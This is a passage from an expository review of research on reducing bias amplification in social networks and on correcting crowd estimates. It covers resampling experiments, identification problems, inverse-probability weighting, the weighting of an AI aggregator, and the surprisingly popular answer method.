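| Judgments shown that were correct | | 62.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary counts raised choices of the paid color by 2.7 percentage points and resampled counts raised them by only 0.5, so resampling removed about four fifths of the amplification. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of network is roughly 0.7 to 4 points.

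Resampling preserved most of the gain in accuracy from judging in a network. People in ordinary networks were right 5.6 percentage points more often than people judging alone, and people in resampling networks were right 4.7 points more often. The 0.9-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with resampling reducing accuracy by about two points.

The people judging alone also show what would happen if a website hid its counts. In this task, they were about as biased as people who saw resampled counts but less accurate, so resampling was better than showing no counts.

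The same figures can also measure disagreement between the two payment groups. Among people judging alone, those paid for green said green 8.0 points more often than those paid for blue. The gap was 13.4 points in ordinary networks and 9.0 points in resampling networks.

### Balanced counts, biased viewers

Resampling made the information people saw almost evenly balanced, with 50.8 percent of it favoring the color they were paid for. They still chose that color 54.5 percent of the time because they wanted it themselves.

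The model of the dot task accounts for both figures. In ordinary networks, the average count contained 0.51 more judgments for the paid color than an even split. At the first experiment's weight of 0.232 per judgment, this excess adds 0.12 to a viewer's log-odds, or a little under three percentage points. In resampling networks, the average excess was only 0.06 judgments, which adds less than half a point. Starting from the 54.0 percent of people judging alone, the model predicts about 56.8 percent in ordinary networks and 54.4 percent in resampling networks. The observed figures were 56.7 and 54.5 percent. A weight estimated from one group of participants fits another group well, which is encouraging, although sampling error could easily have made the match worse.

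Each wave introduces bias again, so the algorithm has to correct every wave. About 54.4 percent of the judgments available for resampling favored the paid color, judging by the averages for the waves that produced them. Reweighting therefore accounts for about 3.6 of the 5.6 percentage points by which the information in the two kinds of network differed. The other two points arose because earlier waves had also seen resampled counts, which made them less biased.

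*Many Mickles Make a Muckle* found a similar pattern with gender stereotypes. Its transmission chains began with material that contained no stereotypes, but the first participants reintroduced some because their memory errors were slightly biased. By the fourth generation, when the material contained stereotypes, the memory bias had become stronger. If other biases behave this way, balanced information would not prevent a bias from returning, but it might keep people from becoming more biased.

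Resampling also made the information more accurate, although the algorithm did not know the right answers. A likely reason is that it gives extra weight to judgments that go against a person's usual lean, which are especially informative.

Viewers do not seem to have benefited from this improvement. The model predicts that they would be right about 63 percent of the time, slightly above the observed 62.1 percent. Random draws make individual counts noisier, but in the model this lowers accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the rest of the shortfall may be chance.

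### When biased people share more

In the second experiment, before resampling, everyone's judgments had the same chance of reaching the next wave. The third experiment, in May 2023, tested whether resampling still works when the most biased people are the most visible.

This experiment had 960 participants and only one step of transmission. The first 320 people, divided into 40 networks of eight, judged pictures alone. Half were paid for green and half for blue. Hardy and colleagues estimated each person's bias and made the chance of passing on a judgment proportional to the size of that bias, regardless of its direction. Two more groups of 320 then judged the same kinds of pictures. One saw counts of judgments drawn from this skewed selection, and the other saw counts corrected by resampling.

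A small example shows what such sharing does. Suppose four people have biases toward green of 0.7, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, which average 0.2. The first person's judgments are seven times as likely to be passed on as the third person's. Averaged over the judgments that others see, the bias is

(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4

or twice the average for the group. On an ambiguous picture, the four would say green 55 percent of the time, but 60 percent of the judgments that others see would be green. The resampling in this experiment therefore included the adjustment for how often people share.

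| | Chose paid color | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 52.7% | |
| Skewed sharing | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Skewed sharing, then resampling | 54.0% | 59.9% |

Resampling reduced choices of the paid color by 3.6 points and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Choices of that color remained 1.3 points above the level of people judging alone, but this difference is about one standard error, so it may not reflect real amplification.

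The experiment cannot show how much harm the skewed sharing did, because no group saw ordinary counts. The increase of 4.9 points in a single step is larger than the 2.7 points in the second experiment, but the skew probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The model predicts an increase of only about one point from a single ordinary count and about two from a skewed one, if the skew doubles the average bias as in the example. These participants also had to meet stricter requirements for past work on the platform, and they may have paid more attention to the counts.

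The two waves may also have differed by chance. Everyone who judged alone was in the first wave and everyone who saw counts was in the second, so the comparison between them was not randomized. If the second wave was more biased to begin with, both groups that saw counts would look worse. The comparison between skewed and resampled counts avoids this problem, because Hardy and colleagues randomly assigned second-wave participants to one or the other.

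Hardy and colleagues also used the same estimates of bias to skew the sharing and to correct it, so the algorithm had exact figures for how much more often each person's judgments were shared. This gave the correction an advantage it would lack elsewhere, since a platform would have to estimate those figures from people's behavior.

In *The friendship paradox*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment comparing a skewed view with a full one, although the skew came from popularity rather than bias. They placed 320 people in networks of 20, where each person had one to four connections. Players chose a number from 0 to 30 and earned the most if it was halfway between the average choice of the other 19 players and a personal reference value. The reference value was 0 for players with one connection and rose by 10 for each additional one, so popular players had reason to choose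 higher numbers.

Half of the participants saw only their neighbors' previous choices, and the other half saw everyone's. Suppose a player's two neighbors chose 18 on average, while all 19 other players, including those two, chose 12 on average. If the player's reference value is 10, the best choice is 11, halfway between 10 and 12. A player who treats the neighbors as typical would choose 14, halfway between 10 and 18.

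Participants who saw only their neighbors' choices treated those neighbors as typical. In the first ten rounds, their choices averaged 0.12 below the best response to their neighbors and 1.09 above the best response to the whole network. Those who saw everyone's choices were within 0.03 of the best response to the whole network. The difference persisted over 30 rounds, even though all participants had a map of the network and could have worked out that their neighbors were unusually popular. Moving half the participants to new positions for ten rounds had little effect.

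People did not correct for the skew even when they could, which strengthens the case for correcting the information itself. The results also suggest that the problem depends on the network's complexity. In an earlier experiment with a simple, symmetric network of nine people, Charness and colleagues found little distortion unless participants lacked information about its structure. However, those participants were trying to match a group average rather than judge a fact, and the remedy was to show everyone's choices rather than a weighted sample.

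### Larger and more unequal networks

The networks in the dot experiments were small and regular. Every person in a wave saw judgments from the same eight people, and nobody was more popular than anyone else. Hardy and colleagues tested whether resampling would still work in less regular networks by simulating networks of 64, 128 and 256 people with the model they had fitted to the first experiment.

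Each simulated person saw the judgments of eight others, but some had far more viewers than others. The number of viewers followed a *power law*, in which the chance of having *k* viewers is roughly proportional to *k*^(−*a*). Having ten times as many viewers is 1,000 times less likely if *a* is 3, but only about 32 times less likely if *a* is 1.5, so at 1.5 a few people become very influential. Hardy and colleagues used values of *a* of 1.5, 2 and 3.

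The simulations included 100 sets of networks for each of the nine combinations of size and inequality. Each set contained a green-leaning and a blue-leaning network, each run once with ordinary counts and once with resampled ones. Both runs used the same simulated people, connections and first-round judgments. The simulated people judged 16 pictures in each of eight rounds, and the algorithm had to estimate their biases from their answers, as in the experiments.

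Resampling reduced bias and slightly increased accuracy in all nine combinations. Both effects were statistically significant, but an effect could be significant here without being large. Even the smallest networks produced more than 1.4 million judgments of each kind after the first round, and with that many, a difference of little more than a tenth of a percentage point is significant.

The simulations show that the method can work even when some people have many more viewers than others. This was not obvious, because the weights corrected for people's biases but not for how many viewers they had, so an influential person's random mistakes still reached many others. The simulations cannot test whether people behave as the model assumes. The simulated people all responded to counts as Hardy and colleagues had estimated from the first experiment. They also did not remember their own earlier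 answers, although they judged the same pictures repeatedly. Real people who stay in a network may stick to their first answers, as many did in the experiments where networks reduced bias.

*Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) pursues the same goal by comparing several methods of personalizing news feeds in simulation, including two based on deep learning. A *greedy* algorithm, which makes the best immediate choice at each step, showed simulated users a less biased selection of people, and its feeds were about as useful to them. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how such feeds would affect people's judgments.

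### How strong the evidence is

The effects in the experiments were small. In the second experiment, resampling changed the answer to about one question in 45 compared with ordinary counts, partly because there was little amplification to remove. The payment had a weaker effect than in the first experiment. When participants saw a tied count, being paid for green instead of blue raised their log-odds of saying green by 0.37, down from 0.76.

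Before collecting the data, Hardy and colleagues simulated the second experiment 100 times, and all their predictions held in 99 of the simulations. Those simulations assumed biases as strong as in the first experiment, so the real experiment was less likely to detect an effect than they had planned.

Hardy and colleagues preregistered the sample sizes and main analyses of all three experiments, meaning that they recorded them publicly in advance. This makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result. The published analyses differ slightly from the plans. For the second experiment, the planned statistical model allowed for lasting differences between networks as well as between people, while the published one allowed only for differences between people. The researchers report the results of both models. The table gives the test statistic for each comparison of bias, which must exceed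 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Comparison | Published model | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks and alone | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Resampling and ordinary networks | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Resampling networks and alone | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The main conclusion holds in both models, and the evidence that resampling reduces bias is stronger in the planned one. But the planned model gives weaker evidence that resampling removed the amplification entirely, because the difference from people judging alone is almost exactly at the threshold. A small amount of remaining amplification would fit the theory, which predicts that resampled counts still pass on a little bias.

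In the third experiment, Hardy and colleagues also dropped the differences between networks from their model, because the software could not estimate them properly. They report that including them would not have changed the findings. They had not originally planned to compare the information people saw in the second experiment, but the difference was too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

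More seriously, chance runs on single pictures can carry over from wave to wave, as in the first experiment. Neither statistical model for the second experiment allowed for such runs. A rough calculation from the fitted model suggests that they increase the standard error of the difference between the two kinds of network from about 0.8 to 1.2 or 1.3 points. The observed difference of 2.2 points is then suggestive but not conclusive on its own.

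The third experiment does not have this weakness, because it had only one step, so chance runs could not build up, and both groups saw counts based on the same first-wave judgments. The difference of 3.6 points was about 2.7 times its standard error. Since the two experiments used different participants and gave consistent results, chance is unlikely to explain the reduction in bias.

It is less clear whether the full method was necessary. Everyone in a network had the same payment, so subtracting about 0.3 from every count of judgments for the paid color would have balanced the information about as well, on average. Neither experiment compared resampling with this simpler adjustment. Estimating each person's bias separately should matter more when people in a network have very different biases, or when nobody knows in advance which direction those biases take.

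### From dots to opinions

Hardy and colleagues used a payment to create an unusual bias, a wish for green dots. It lasted about five minutes, and nobody had any reason to defend it afterward. Using such a bias made the experiments possible, because the researchers could assign biases at random and knew the right answers. But they caution that adjusted information may have less influence on beliefs connected with people's identities and experiences.

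Participants were also unaware of the adjustment, so they had no reason to doubt the counts. If a platform disclosed that it used resampling, people might give the counts less weight, which would reduce both the amplification of bias and the gain in accuracy. People who considered the adjustment manipulative might react against it. The experiments provide no evidence about how people would respond to disclosure.

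All participants lived in the United States and worked on Mechanical Turk, and Hardy and colleagues do not claim that this group was representative. People who failed a comprehension test three times could not take part. Random assignment makes the comparisons between conditions fair within this group, but the size of the effect could differ among people who pay less attention or who know the others in their network.

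The amount of bias to correct also depends on how people learn about one another's judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* mainly studies people who interact with AI systems, but it includes a chain made up only of people. Participants saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each with one earlier participant's judgment of whether the faces were more sad or more happy, and then judged ten new sets on their own. The earlier participants had a small bias, which the chain did not amplify. Unlike participants in the dot experiments, these people saw one response at a time instead of a count, and saw no one else's answers about the new sets. In a setting like this, resampling would have little or no amplification to remove.

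Hardy and colleagues published their results in December 2023. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the resampling experiments, and no one appears to have published a test of the method on a working social media platform. The evidence that resampling changes people's judgments therefore comes from two experiments by one team, both using the same task.

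## What reweighting must know, and the shared bias it cannot see

Resampling compares how a biased person answers with how an unbiased person would. Hardy and colleagues estimate both from the judgments, without using the right answers. Judgments alone can show how much people's biases differ, but not how far any of them is from zero.

### A shift that changes no judgments

In the model behind the weights, a person's log-odds of saying green about a picture are the evidence in the picture plus the person's bias, γ + β. Adding any number *c* to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the evidence in every picture leaves the sum unchanged:

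(γ − *c*) + (β + *c*) = γ + β

Each person's chance of giving any particular answer is then the same under every version, so no number of judgments can show which version is correct. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*.

Suppose everyone leans toward green by 0.5, and the evidence in three pictures is −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At least two other explanations would fit people's answers equally well.

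| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence if everyone's bias is 0.5 (the truth) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evidence if everyone's bias is 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evidence if everyone's bias is 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| People who say green | 50% | 62% | 73% |

If five of eight people say green about the second picture, an algorithm given their bias would adjust the share of green answers to 50 percent, while one that treated them as unbiased would leave it at 62.5 percent.

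The fitted model does settle on one account, because Hardy and colleagues gave it priors. Each person's bias and each picture's evidence come from a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3. These priors imply that

estimated average bias = average log-odds of saying green × pictures / (pictures + people)

If 224 people share a bias of 0.5 and the true evidence in the 16 pictures averages zero, the model would estimate an average bias of only 0.03. It would attribute nearly all of the shared bias to evidence in the pictures, because moving 16 values away from zero is less improbable than moving 224. Recruiting more people would therefore make the estimate worse. With 224 people, resampling would adjust the five-to-three split to about 61.7 percent green.

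Test designers know this ambiguity well. The Rasch model, a standard way of analyzing exams, subtracts a question's difficulty from a student's ability, so raising every ability and every difficulty by the same amount doesn't change its predictions. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) fixes the zero point by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) discusses the same problem in models that place people on a political scale, where one remedy is to set the average position to zero. These choices don't affect comparisons among students or among politicians. But in resampling, zero is the target, so its location determines which judgments get extra weight.

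### Why the second experiment escaped the problem

In their second experiment, Hardy and colleagues fitted the model to the green-paid and blue-paid networks together. From the second wave on, the model used the judgments of 112 people from each side. Everyone earned the same amount per dot, so the two biases should have been about equally strong and averaged close to zero. The model could then separate bias from evidence by comparing the two groups.

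Fitting the two sides separately would have removed most of the correction. If the 112 green-paid people leaned toward green by 0.5, the priors would have led to an estimated average bias of only 0.06, and the estimated evidence in every picture would have shifted toward green by the other 0.44. In the model for the blue-paid people, the estimates for the same pictures would have shifted toward blue by 0.44. Each model would have fitted its own data well, so the mistake would have been visible only by comparing the two.

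The balanced design accounts only for the bias that the payment created. If everyone also noticed green more easily, adding a bias of 0.2 toward green, one group would lean 0.7 toward green and the other 0.3 toward blue. The model would still estimate a bias of 0.5 in each direction and count the shared 0.2 as evidence for green.

The first experiment shows signs of such a lean. A picture with 52 green dots is the mirror image of one with 48, so the two should give equally strong evidence in opposite directions. In the preprint's estimates, listed earlier, the midpoint is above zero for both this pair and the pair with 51 and 49 green dots. The average midpoint is 0.13, enough to raise the share of green answers on a balanced picture from 50 to 53 percent. Chance may account for some of this. Resampling would leave any real lean in place.

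### What "unbiased" means here

Judgments can show how far each person's bias is from the population average, but not how far it is from zero. If every bias rises by *c*, the average also rises by *c*, so each person's distance from the average stays the same. An algorithm that corrects toward the average therefore computes the same weights under every account in the table. When everyone has a bias of exactly 0.5, the algorithm gives all judgments equal weight and on average changes nothing.

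"Unbiased" thus means representative of a reference population, and someone has to choose that population. If 80 percent of a website's users lean toward green by 0.5 and 20 percent lean toward blue by 0.5, the average user leans toward green by 0.3, so the target for a neutral picture is 57 percent green. Weighting the two camps equally would make the target 50 percent. No one can tell from the judgments alone which target is better.

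When a population is wrong on average, a representative sample of its judgments will be wrong too. The typical guess among a very large crowd of Dutch casino visitors was 86 percent too high, and a perfectly representative sample of their guesses would have been just as far off.

Resampling to match the population average can even make an accurate group less accurate. Suppose the population leans toward green by 0.5, but the evidence in a picture favors blue by 0.3. The average person says green 55 percent of the time, while people in an unbiased network say green 43 percent of the time. The network appears to lean toward blue compared with the population, so resampling would raise the share of green in its counts to about 55 percent. The judgments would be the same if the population were unbiased, the picture favored green by 0.2 and the network leaned toward blue, but then resampling would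 help.

More judgments from the same population cannot distinguish accuracy from shared bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, make this point about people and AI systems that check the labels in a dataset. Reviewers may repeatedly agree on a label because it is correct or because they share a bias toward the same wrong one. Yang and colleagues therefore study when to stop collecting reviews and turn to a more informative source.

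### Questions without a true answer

Questions of value may have no correct answer against which to judge the population's shared view. Hardy and colleagues emphasize that their method does not require knowing a right answer, or even that one exists. If the question were whether a policy is fair, γ would represent how acceptable the policy seems to people in general, and β how far a particular person's view departs from that.

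This answers the objection that nobody can correct a bias without knowing the truth, and answers it well, but it does not explain why the average view of a population should be the standard. Members of a network who share an unpopular moral view would see that view less often after resampling, whether or not they had good reasons for it. This would help readers who want to know what the wider public thinks, but might not help those who want to hear the best arguments.

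A single number may also describe people's values badly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which concerns the labels people give to data, suggests that researchers may reasonably treat everyone's answers as attempts at one truth in tasks such as recognizing objects. But in tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic, disagreement may reflect several coherent interpretations, so researchers should test whether one underlying scale fits the answers before they rely on it.

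The resampling model gives each person one bias for all questions. Someone who leans left by 1 on economic questions and right by 1 on social ones would have an estimated bias near zero if they answered equal numbers of each. The model would then make almost no correction to their judgments, although the person leans strongly on every question.

### What would locate zero

Test designers use *anchor items*, questions that they know work the same way for everyone. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) considers two groups who take a test in which some questions may unfairly favor one of them. A difference in ability between the groups can look exactly like unfairness in all the questions. With at least three questions and very large groups, the answers determine everything except how to separate these two explanations, and a single question known to be fair is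 enough to separate them. According to *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), a similar ambiguity arises when researchers must also infer who belongs to which group.

A picture with exactly 50 dots of each color could serve as an anchor in the dot task. If 62 percent of people say green, their average bias is about 0.5. With 224 people the standard error is about 0.14, so several such pictures would be better than one.

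Knowing the right answer is less helpful when the colors are unequal, because it gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. A pair of mirror-image pictures solves this problem. If people say green 69 percent of the time with 51 green dots and 55 percent with 49, the log-odds are 0.8 and 0.2. Their midpoint, 0.5, is the bias. But the anchor questions must bring out the same bias as the questions of interest, so dot pictures can't be used to measure a political leaning.

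Researchers can also use groups known to lean in opposite directions to find the point of zero bias, as in the second experiment, but only if the groups' biases are equally strong or the ratio between them is known. An experimenter can pay two groups the same amount, but nobody can make conservatives and liberals equally biased about a factual question.

A third option is to measure the answer independently, for example by counting the dots or by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Some methods instead use people's predictions of how others will answer as extra information.

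### Correcting for choices that people do not see

Visible judgments can be unrepresentative even if nobody is biased, as when an online store shows purchases but not decisions against buying. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, Zhao (2026) asked whether people can still learn the truth in such conditions.

The model resembles the line of people choosing a restaurant. Each person has a private signal and sees some of the earlier choices, and the chance that a choice is displayed depends on which option was chosen. Everyone wants the same thing, reasons correctly, and knows both their place in line and how likely each kind of choice is to be displayed. Zhao also assumes that a private signal is occasionally strong enough to overturn almost any earlier belief. This rules out the cascades described earlier, so any failure to learn must come from the selective display of choices.

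Suppose B is the better restaurant, and 60 of the first 100 people went there while 40 went to A. Visits to A have a 90 percent chance of being displayed and visits to B only 30 percent. The next person sees about 36 visits to A and 18 to B, so A looks twice as popular. Dividing each count by its chance of display recovers the original numbers:

A: 36 / 0.9 = 40

B: 18 / 0.3 = 60

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and the resampling algorithm uses the same principle to adjust for how often people share. The observer does not need to know who made each choice, as long as everyone who made the same choice had the same chance of being displayed. Without that condition, many visible visits to A could mean that many people went there, or that a few very visible people did. Even if one type of choice is never displayed, the observer can work out how many people made it by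 subtracting the others from the total.

Zhao's proof that people learn the truth adapts an older argument called the *improvement principle*. Someone who copies a randomly chosen predecessor does as well, on average, as the predecessors did. Someone who also uses their own signal does better, so the quality of decisions keeps rising. The first step fails under selective display. In the example, 60 percent of predecessors chose the better restaurant, but someone who copies a randomly chosen visible predecessor ends up there only 33 percent of the time.

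Zhao repairs this step by imagining a person who first corrects the counts and then chooses at random, picking A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. This person does about as well as the average predecessor, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the line grows. Someone who reasons correctly must do at least as well as this person. As long as decisions fall short of the best possible by some fixed amount, a private signal improves them by at least some minimum amount, so they cannot settle below the best possible level.

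When observers know which people's choices are missing, the gaps are informative too. If visits to A always appear and visits to B never do, a gap means that someone went to B. For two options, Zhao gives an exact condition for learning. If everyone after any given point in the line makes the more visible choice, the chance that a newcomer sees none of those choices must approach zero as the line grows. Otherwise, newcomers sometimes have only a fixed number of early choices to rely on, and the evidence behind those may be misleading.

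Reweighting depends on knowing how likely each choice was to be displayed. In the restaurant example, an observer who believed that visits to B were displayed half the time would correct the counts to 40 for A and 36 for B, and conclude that most people preferred A.

Zhao proves that very small mistakes can also prevent learning. Suppose restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Visits to A are displayed 99 percent of the time and visits to B never are, but everyone believes that visits to A are always displayed. When a visit to A is not displayed, the next diner concludes that the previous diner chose B. Since they believe that the previous diner saw the full history, they infer that the evidence up to that point did not favor A. They then choose B if their own signal favors it even slightly.

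If 30 percent of signals favor the wrong restaurant, at least 0.3 percent of people will choose it, however long the line becomes. "Failure" here means that mistakes never die out. The proof does not show that they become common, and the guaranteed minimum shrinks as the error about display gets smaller. Zhao also leaves open whether learning still succeeds when errors about a particular rule of display are small enough.

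A platform that had to estimate how often people share their judgments could make such errors, unlike the algorithm in the third resampling experiment.

### Giving a minority extra weight

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that when a network gives a majority too much influence, giving the minority extra weight can overcorrect. They study an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and reports a weighted average back to them, but the same mathematics would apply to any source that did this, such as a regularly updated poll.

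In their model, everyone starts with one private estimate of a number. The estimates are unbiased and equally reliable, so the best answer is their simple average. People then repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of other people's, as in DeGroot's model. Each person belongs to a majority or a minority, and homophily *h* is how many times more likely two people are to be connected if they are in the same group.

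A majority three times the size of the minority should have 75 percent of the influence on the final belief, and with no homophily it does. When *h* is 5, minority members give 37.5 percent of their weight to the majority, but majority members give only 6.25 percent of theirs to the minority. The ratio of these weights is 6 to 1, so the majority ends up with 86 percent of the influence.

Now suppose everyone gives the aggregator 10 percent of their weight. At each step, the aggregator's report is half its previous report and half a new average of people's beliefs, in which the majority has 30 percent of the weight and the minority 70. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the aggregator as one more member of the network and find everyone's long-run influence from the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. If both groups rely on the aggregator equally, their formula can be rearranged as

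majority's influence = (1 − *g*) × its influence without the aggregator + *g* × its weight in the aggregator

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as homophily grows without limit. The table applies the formula to this example.

| Homophily | *g* | Majority's influence without aggregator | Majority's influence with aggregator | Weight for the majority that would give it 75% influence |
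|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 86% | 71% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 89% | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.66 | 90% | 50% | 68% |

With no homophily, there is nothing to correct, so the extra weight for the minority creates an error. At a homophily of 5, it offsets most of the majority's excess influence and reduces the error from 11 percentage points to 4. At 20, the error is about as large as it would be without the extra weight, but in the opposite direction. At 50, the two groups hardly hear each other except through the aggregator, so its weights largely determine the outcome, and the majority has 25 points too little influence, compared with 15 too much without the extra weight. In this example, the extra weight helps only when homophily is between about 1.7 and 20.

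Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same pattern occurs whenever the majority has less than half the weight in the aggregator and people rely on the aggregator only a little. They show that the error with the aggregator and the error without it cross exactly twice as homophily rises. If the majority's weight exceeds a certain level, 90 percent in this example, the aggregator increases the error at every level of homophily, because it adds to the majority's influence, which is already too large.

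The formula also shows that weighting the groups by their size is safe when they rely on the aggregator equally. The majority's influence is then an average of its excessive influence and its correct share, which is always closer to the correct share than the excessive influence was. Weighting by size is no longer safe when reliance can differ between the groups. If the aggregator replaces at least half of its report at each step, no single choice of weights improves learning for every pattern of reliance and every level of homophily in a range that extends far enough. Slower updating makes such a choice possible, because the aggregator then depends less on beliefs it has already influenced.

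## Other ways to correct a collective estimate

If everyone shares a bias, it cannot be detected from their judgments alone, so correcting it requires other information. Researchers have used the answers to earlier questions, people's predictions about one another, and their reactions to others' judgments. Some of these methods change what people see, as resampling does, while others change how a group's answers are combined or who influences whom.

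### Showing people selected estimates

People tend to underestimate large quantities, and the size of the error is fairly predictable. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, found that the logarithm of a group's median guess is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the right answer. If the answer is 10,000, the median guess is typically about 4,000. If it is a million, the median guess is about 250,000. Dividing by 0.9 reverses the error:

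log(probable answer) = log(median guess) / 0.9

The figure of 0.9 came from 98 questions in an earlier study, so the method needs the answers to similar past questions, but not the answer to the new one.

Suppose seven people guess 500, 1,000, 2,500, 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 15,000. The median is 4,000, so the probable answer is about 10,000. The person who guessed 1,000 then sees the three guesses closest to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, which are 6,000, 9,000 and 15,000. If this person moves 40 percent of the way toward the geometric mean of those three, also on a logarithmic scale, the new guess is about 2,400. Seeing the three guesses closest to the median would have raised it only to about 1,700.

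Jayles and colleagues tested the method with 216 students in groups of 12. The students answered 36 questions about large quantities, saw from 1 to 11 of the other members' answers, and answered again. A computer chose these answers in one of three ways: at random, by closeness to the group's median, or by closeness to the probable answer. The students did not know about the selection, but every answer they saw came from a member of their group.

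The groups' median answers improved under all three rules. Showing students answers close to the probable answer improved the medians significantly more than showing them random answers, but showing answers close to the median did not. Individual answers also became more accurate under every rule, and slightly more so under the two that did not show answers at random.

Even random answers helped a little, because students gave more weight to answers above their own than to answers below. This partly offset the underestimation, although Jayles and colleagues caution that people might not do the same with other kinds of question.

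Like resampling, the method can only show answers that somebody has given. It also has no effect when people see everyone's answers, because then there is nothing to select.

### Recalibrating the combined answer

A researcher who only wants a better collective estimate can adjust the group's answer directly. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked 812 people to guess how many objects were in a jar. Each person saw one of five jars, which held between 54 and 27,852 objects. The logarithms of the guesses roughly followed a bell curve, and its center rose steadily with the true number *J*:

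ln(median guess) = 0.87 ln *J* + 0.68

Solving for *J* gives the corrected median:

*J* = exp[(ln(median guess) − 0.68) / 0.87]

If the median guess for a new jar is 1,000, the corrected estimate is about 1,280.

The spread of the guesses also grew with the number of objects, so the ordinary average has a different bias from the median. For a jar of 659 objects, the fitted curves predict a median guess of about 560 and an average of about 735. For 27,852 objects, they predict a median of about 14,500 and an average of about 35,500. Kao and colleagues therefore designed a separate correction for the average. A third method finds the number of objects that would make the whole set of guesses most probable.

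In simulations based on the fitted curves, each of the three corrections beat each of five standard ways of averaging in 58 to 78 percent of cases. The advantage was somewhat weaker when the simulations drew on people's actual guesses. A researcher then needed about 200 guesses about known quantities before the corrections outperformed all five standard methods.

The corrections assume that people guess independently. When Kao and colleagues simulated people who saw one another's guesses and revised their own, the third method became much less accurate for large quantities, probably because such revisions narrow the spread of guesses, and under this method a narrow spread implies a small number. The corrected average remained accurate.

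A more basic problem is that the bias may change direction. In 2015, the Dutch casino visitors' typical guess was far too high, and the formula would have raised the estimate from 41,278 to about 92,000, more than four times the right answer. In the two earlier years, visitors guessed too low, so the same formula would have moved the estimate in the right direction.

Jayles and colleagues compared their method with recalibration, which divides the logarithm of each student's first answer by 0.9. Both methods improved the groups' median answers by about the same amount, but recalibration made individual answers worse. It raises guesses that are already too high and spreads all the guesses further apart. In the example with seven people, it would turn 1,000 into about 2,200 and 15,000 into about 44,000. By contrast, showing people selected estimates brings their answers closer together.

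### The surprisingly popular answer

Other methods don't need past questions, because they ask people to predict one another's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said "yes", probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city. People who knew the right answer said "no" and expected most others to get it wrong. People who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them. On average, people therefore predicted a larger share of "yes" votes than there actually was, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

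Prelec and colleagues also gave a numerical version with ideal reasoners. Before consulting their own memory, everyone gives odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. They all know that 95 percent of people would say yes if it were, and 67 percent if it were not. They treat their own vote as evidence:

- A yes vote is 10/7 times as likely if Philadelphia is the capital. The odds become 7/5 × 10/7, or 2 to 1 in favor. A yes voter therefore predicts that 2/3 × 95 + 1/3 × 67, or 86 percent, will say yes.
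- A no vote is only 1/7 as likely if Philadelphia is the capital. The odds become 7/5 × 1/7, or 5 to 1 against. A no voter predicts that 1/6 × 95 + 5/6 × 67, or 71 percent, will say yes.

Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, but 67 percent of respondents say it is. On average, they predict that 81 percent will say so. "No" therefore gets 33 percent of the answers when respondents predicted 19 percent, and it wins because it is more popular than predicted. The next table compares this with a question about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina.

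| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that it is the capital | 58% | 33% |
| Would say yes if it were | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

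The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, but the right answers are opposite, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions differ between the questions, so a rule that also uses them can.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

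The gain was largest for state capitals, at 48 percent, and was only 14 percent for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which limited how much the method could correct. Prelec and colleagues point out that people who find prediction too hard are likely to answer this way, and that their predictions move the result closer to the majority's.

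The art study shows how the method can correct a bias that comes from shared knowledge. Most paintings are cheap, so a low price is a sensible guess for someone who doesn't recognize a painting. But a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. An average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 painting above $30,000, while the majority of professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Under the new rule, a high price needed only about 25 percent of the votes to win, because people expected few such votes.

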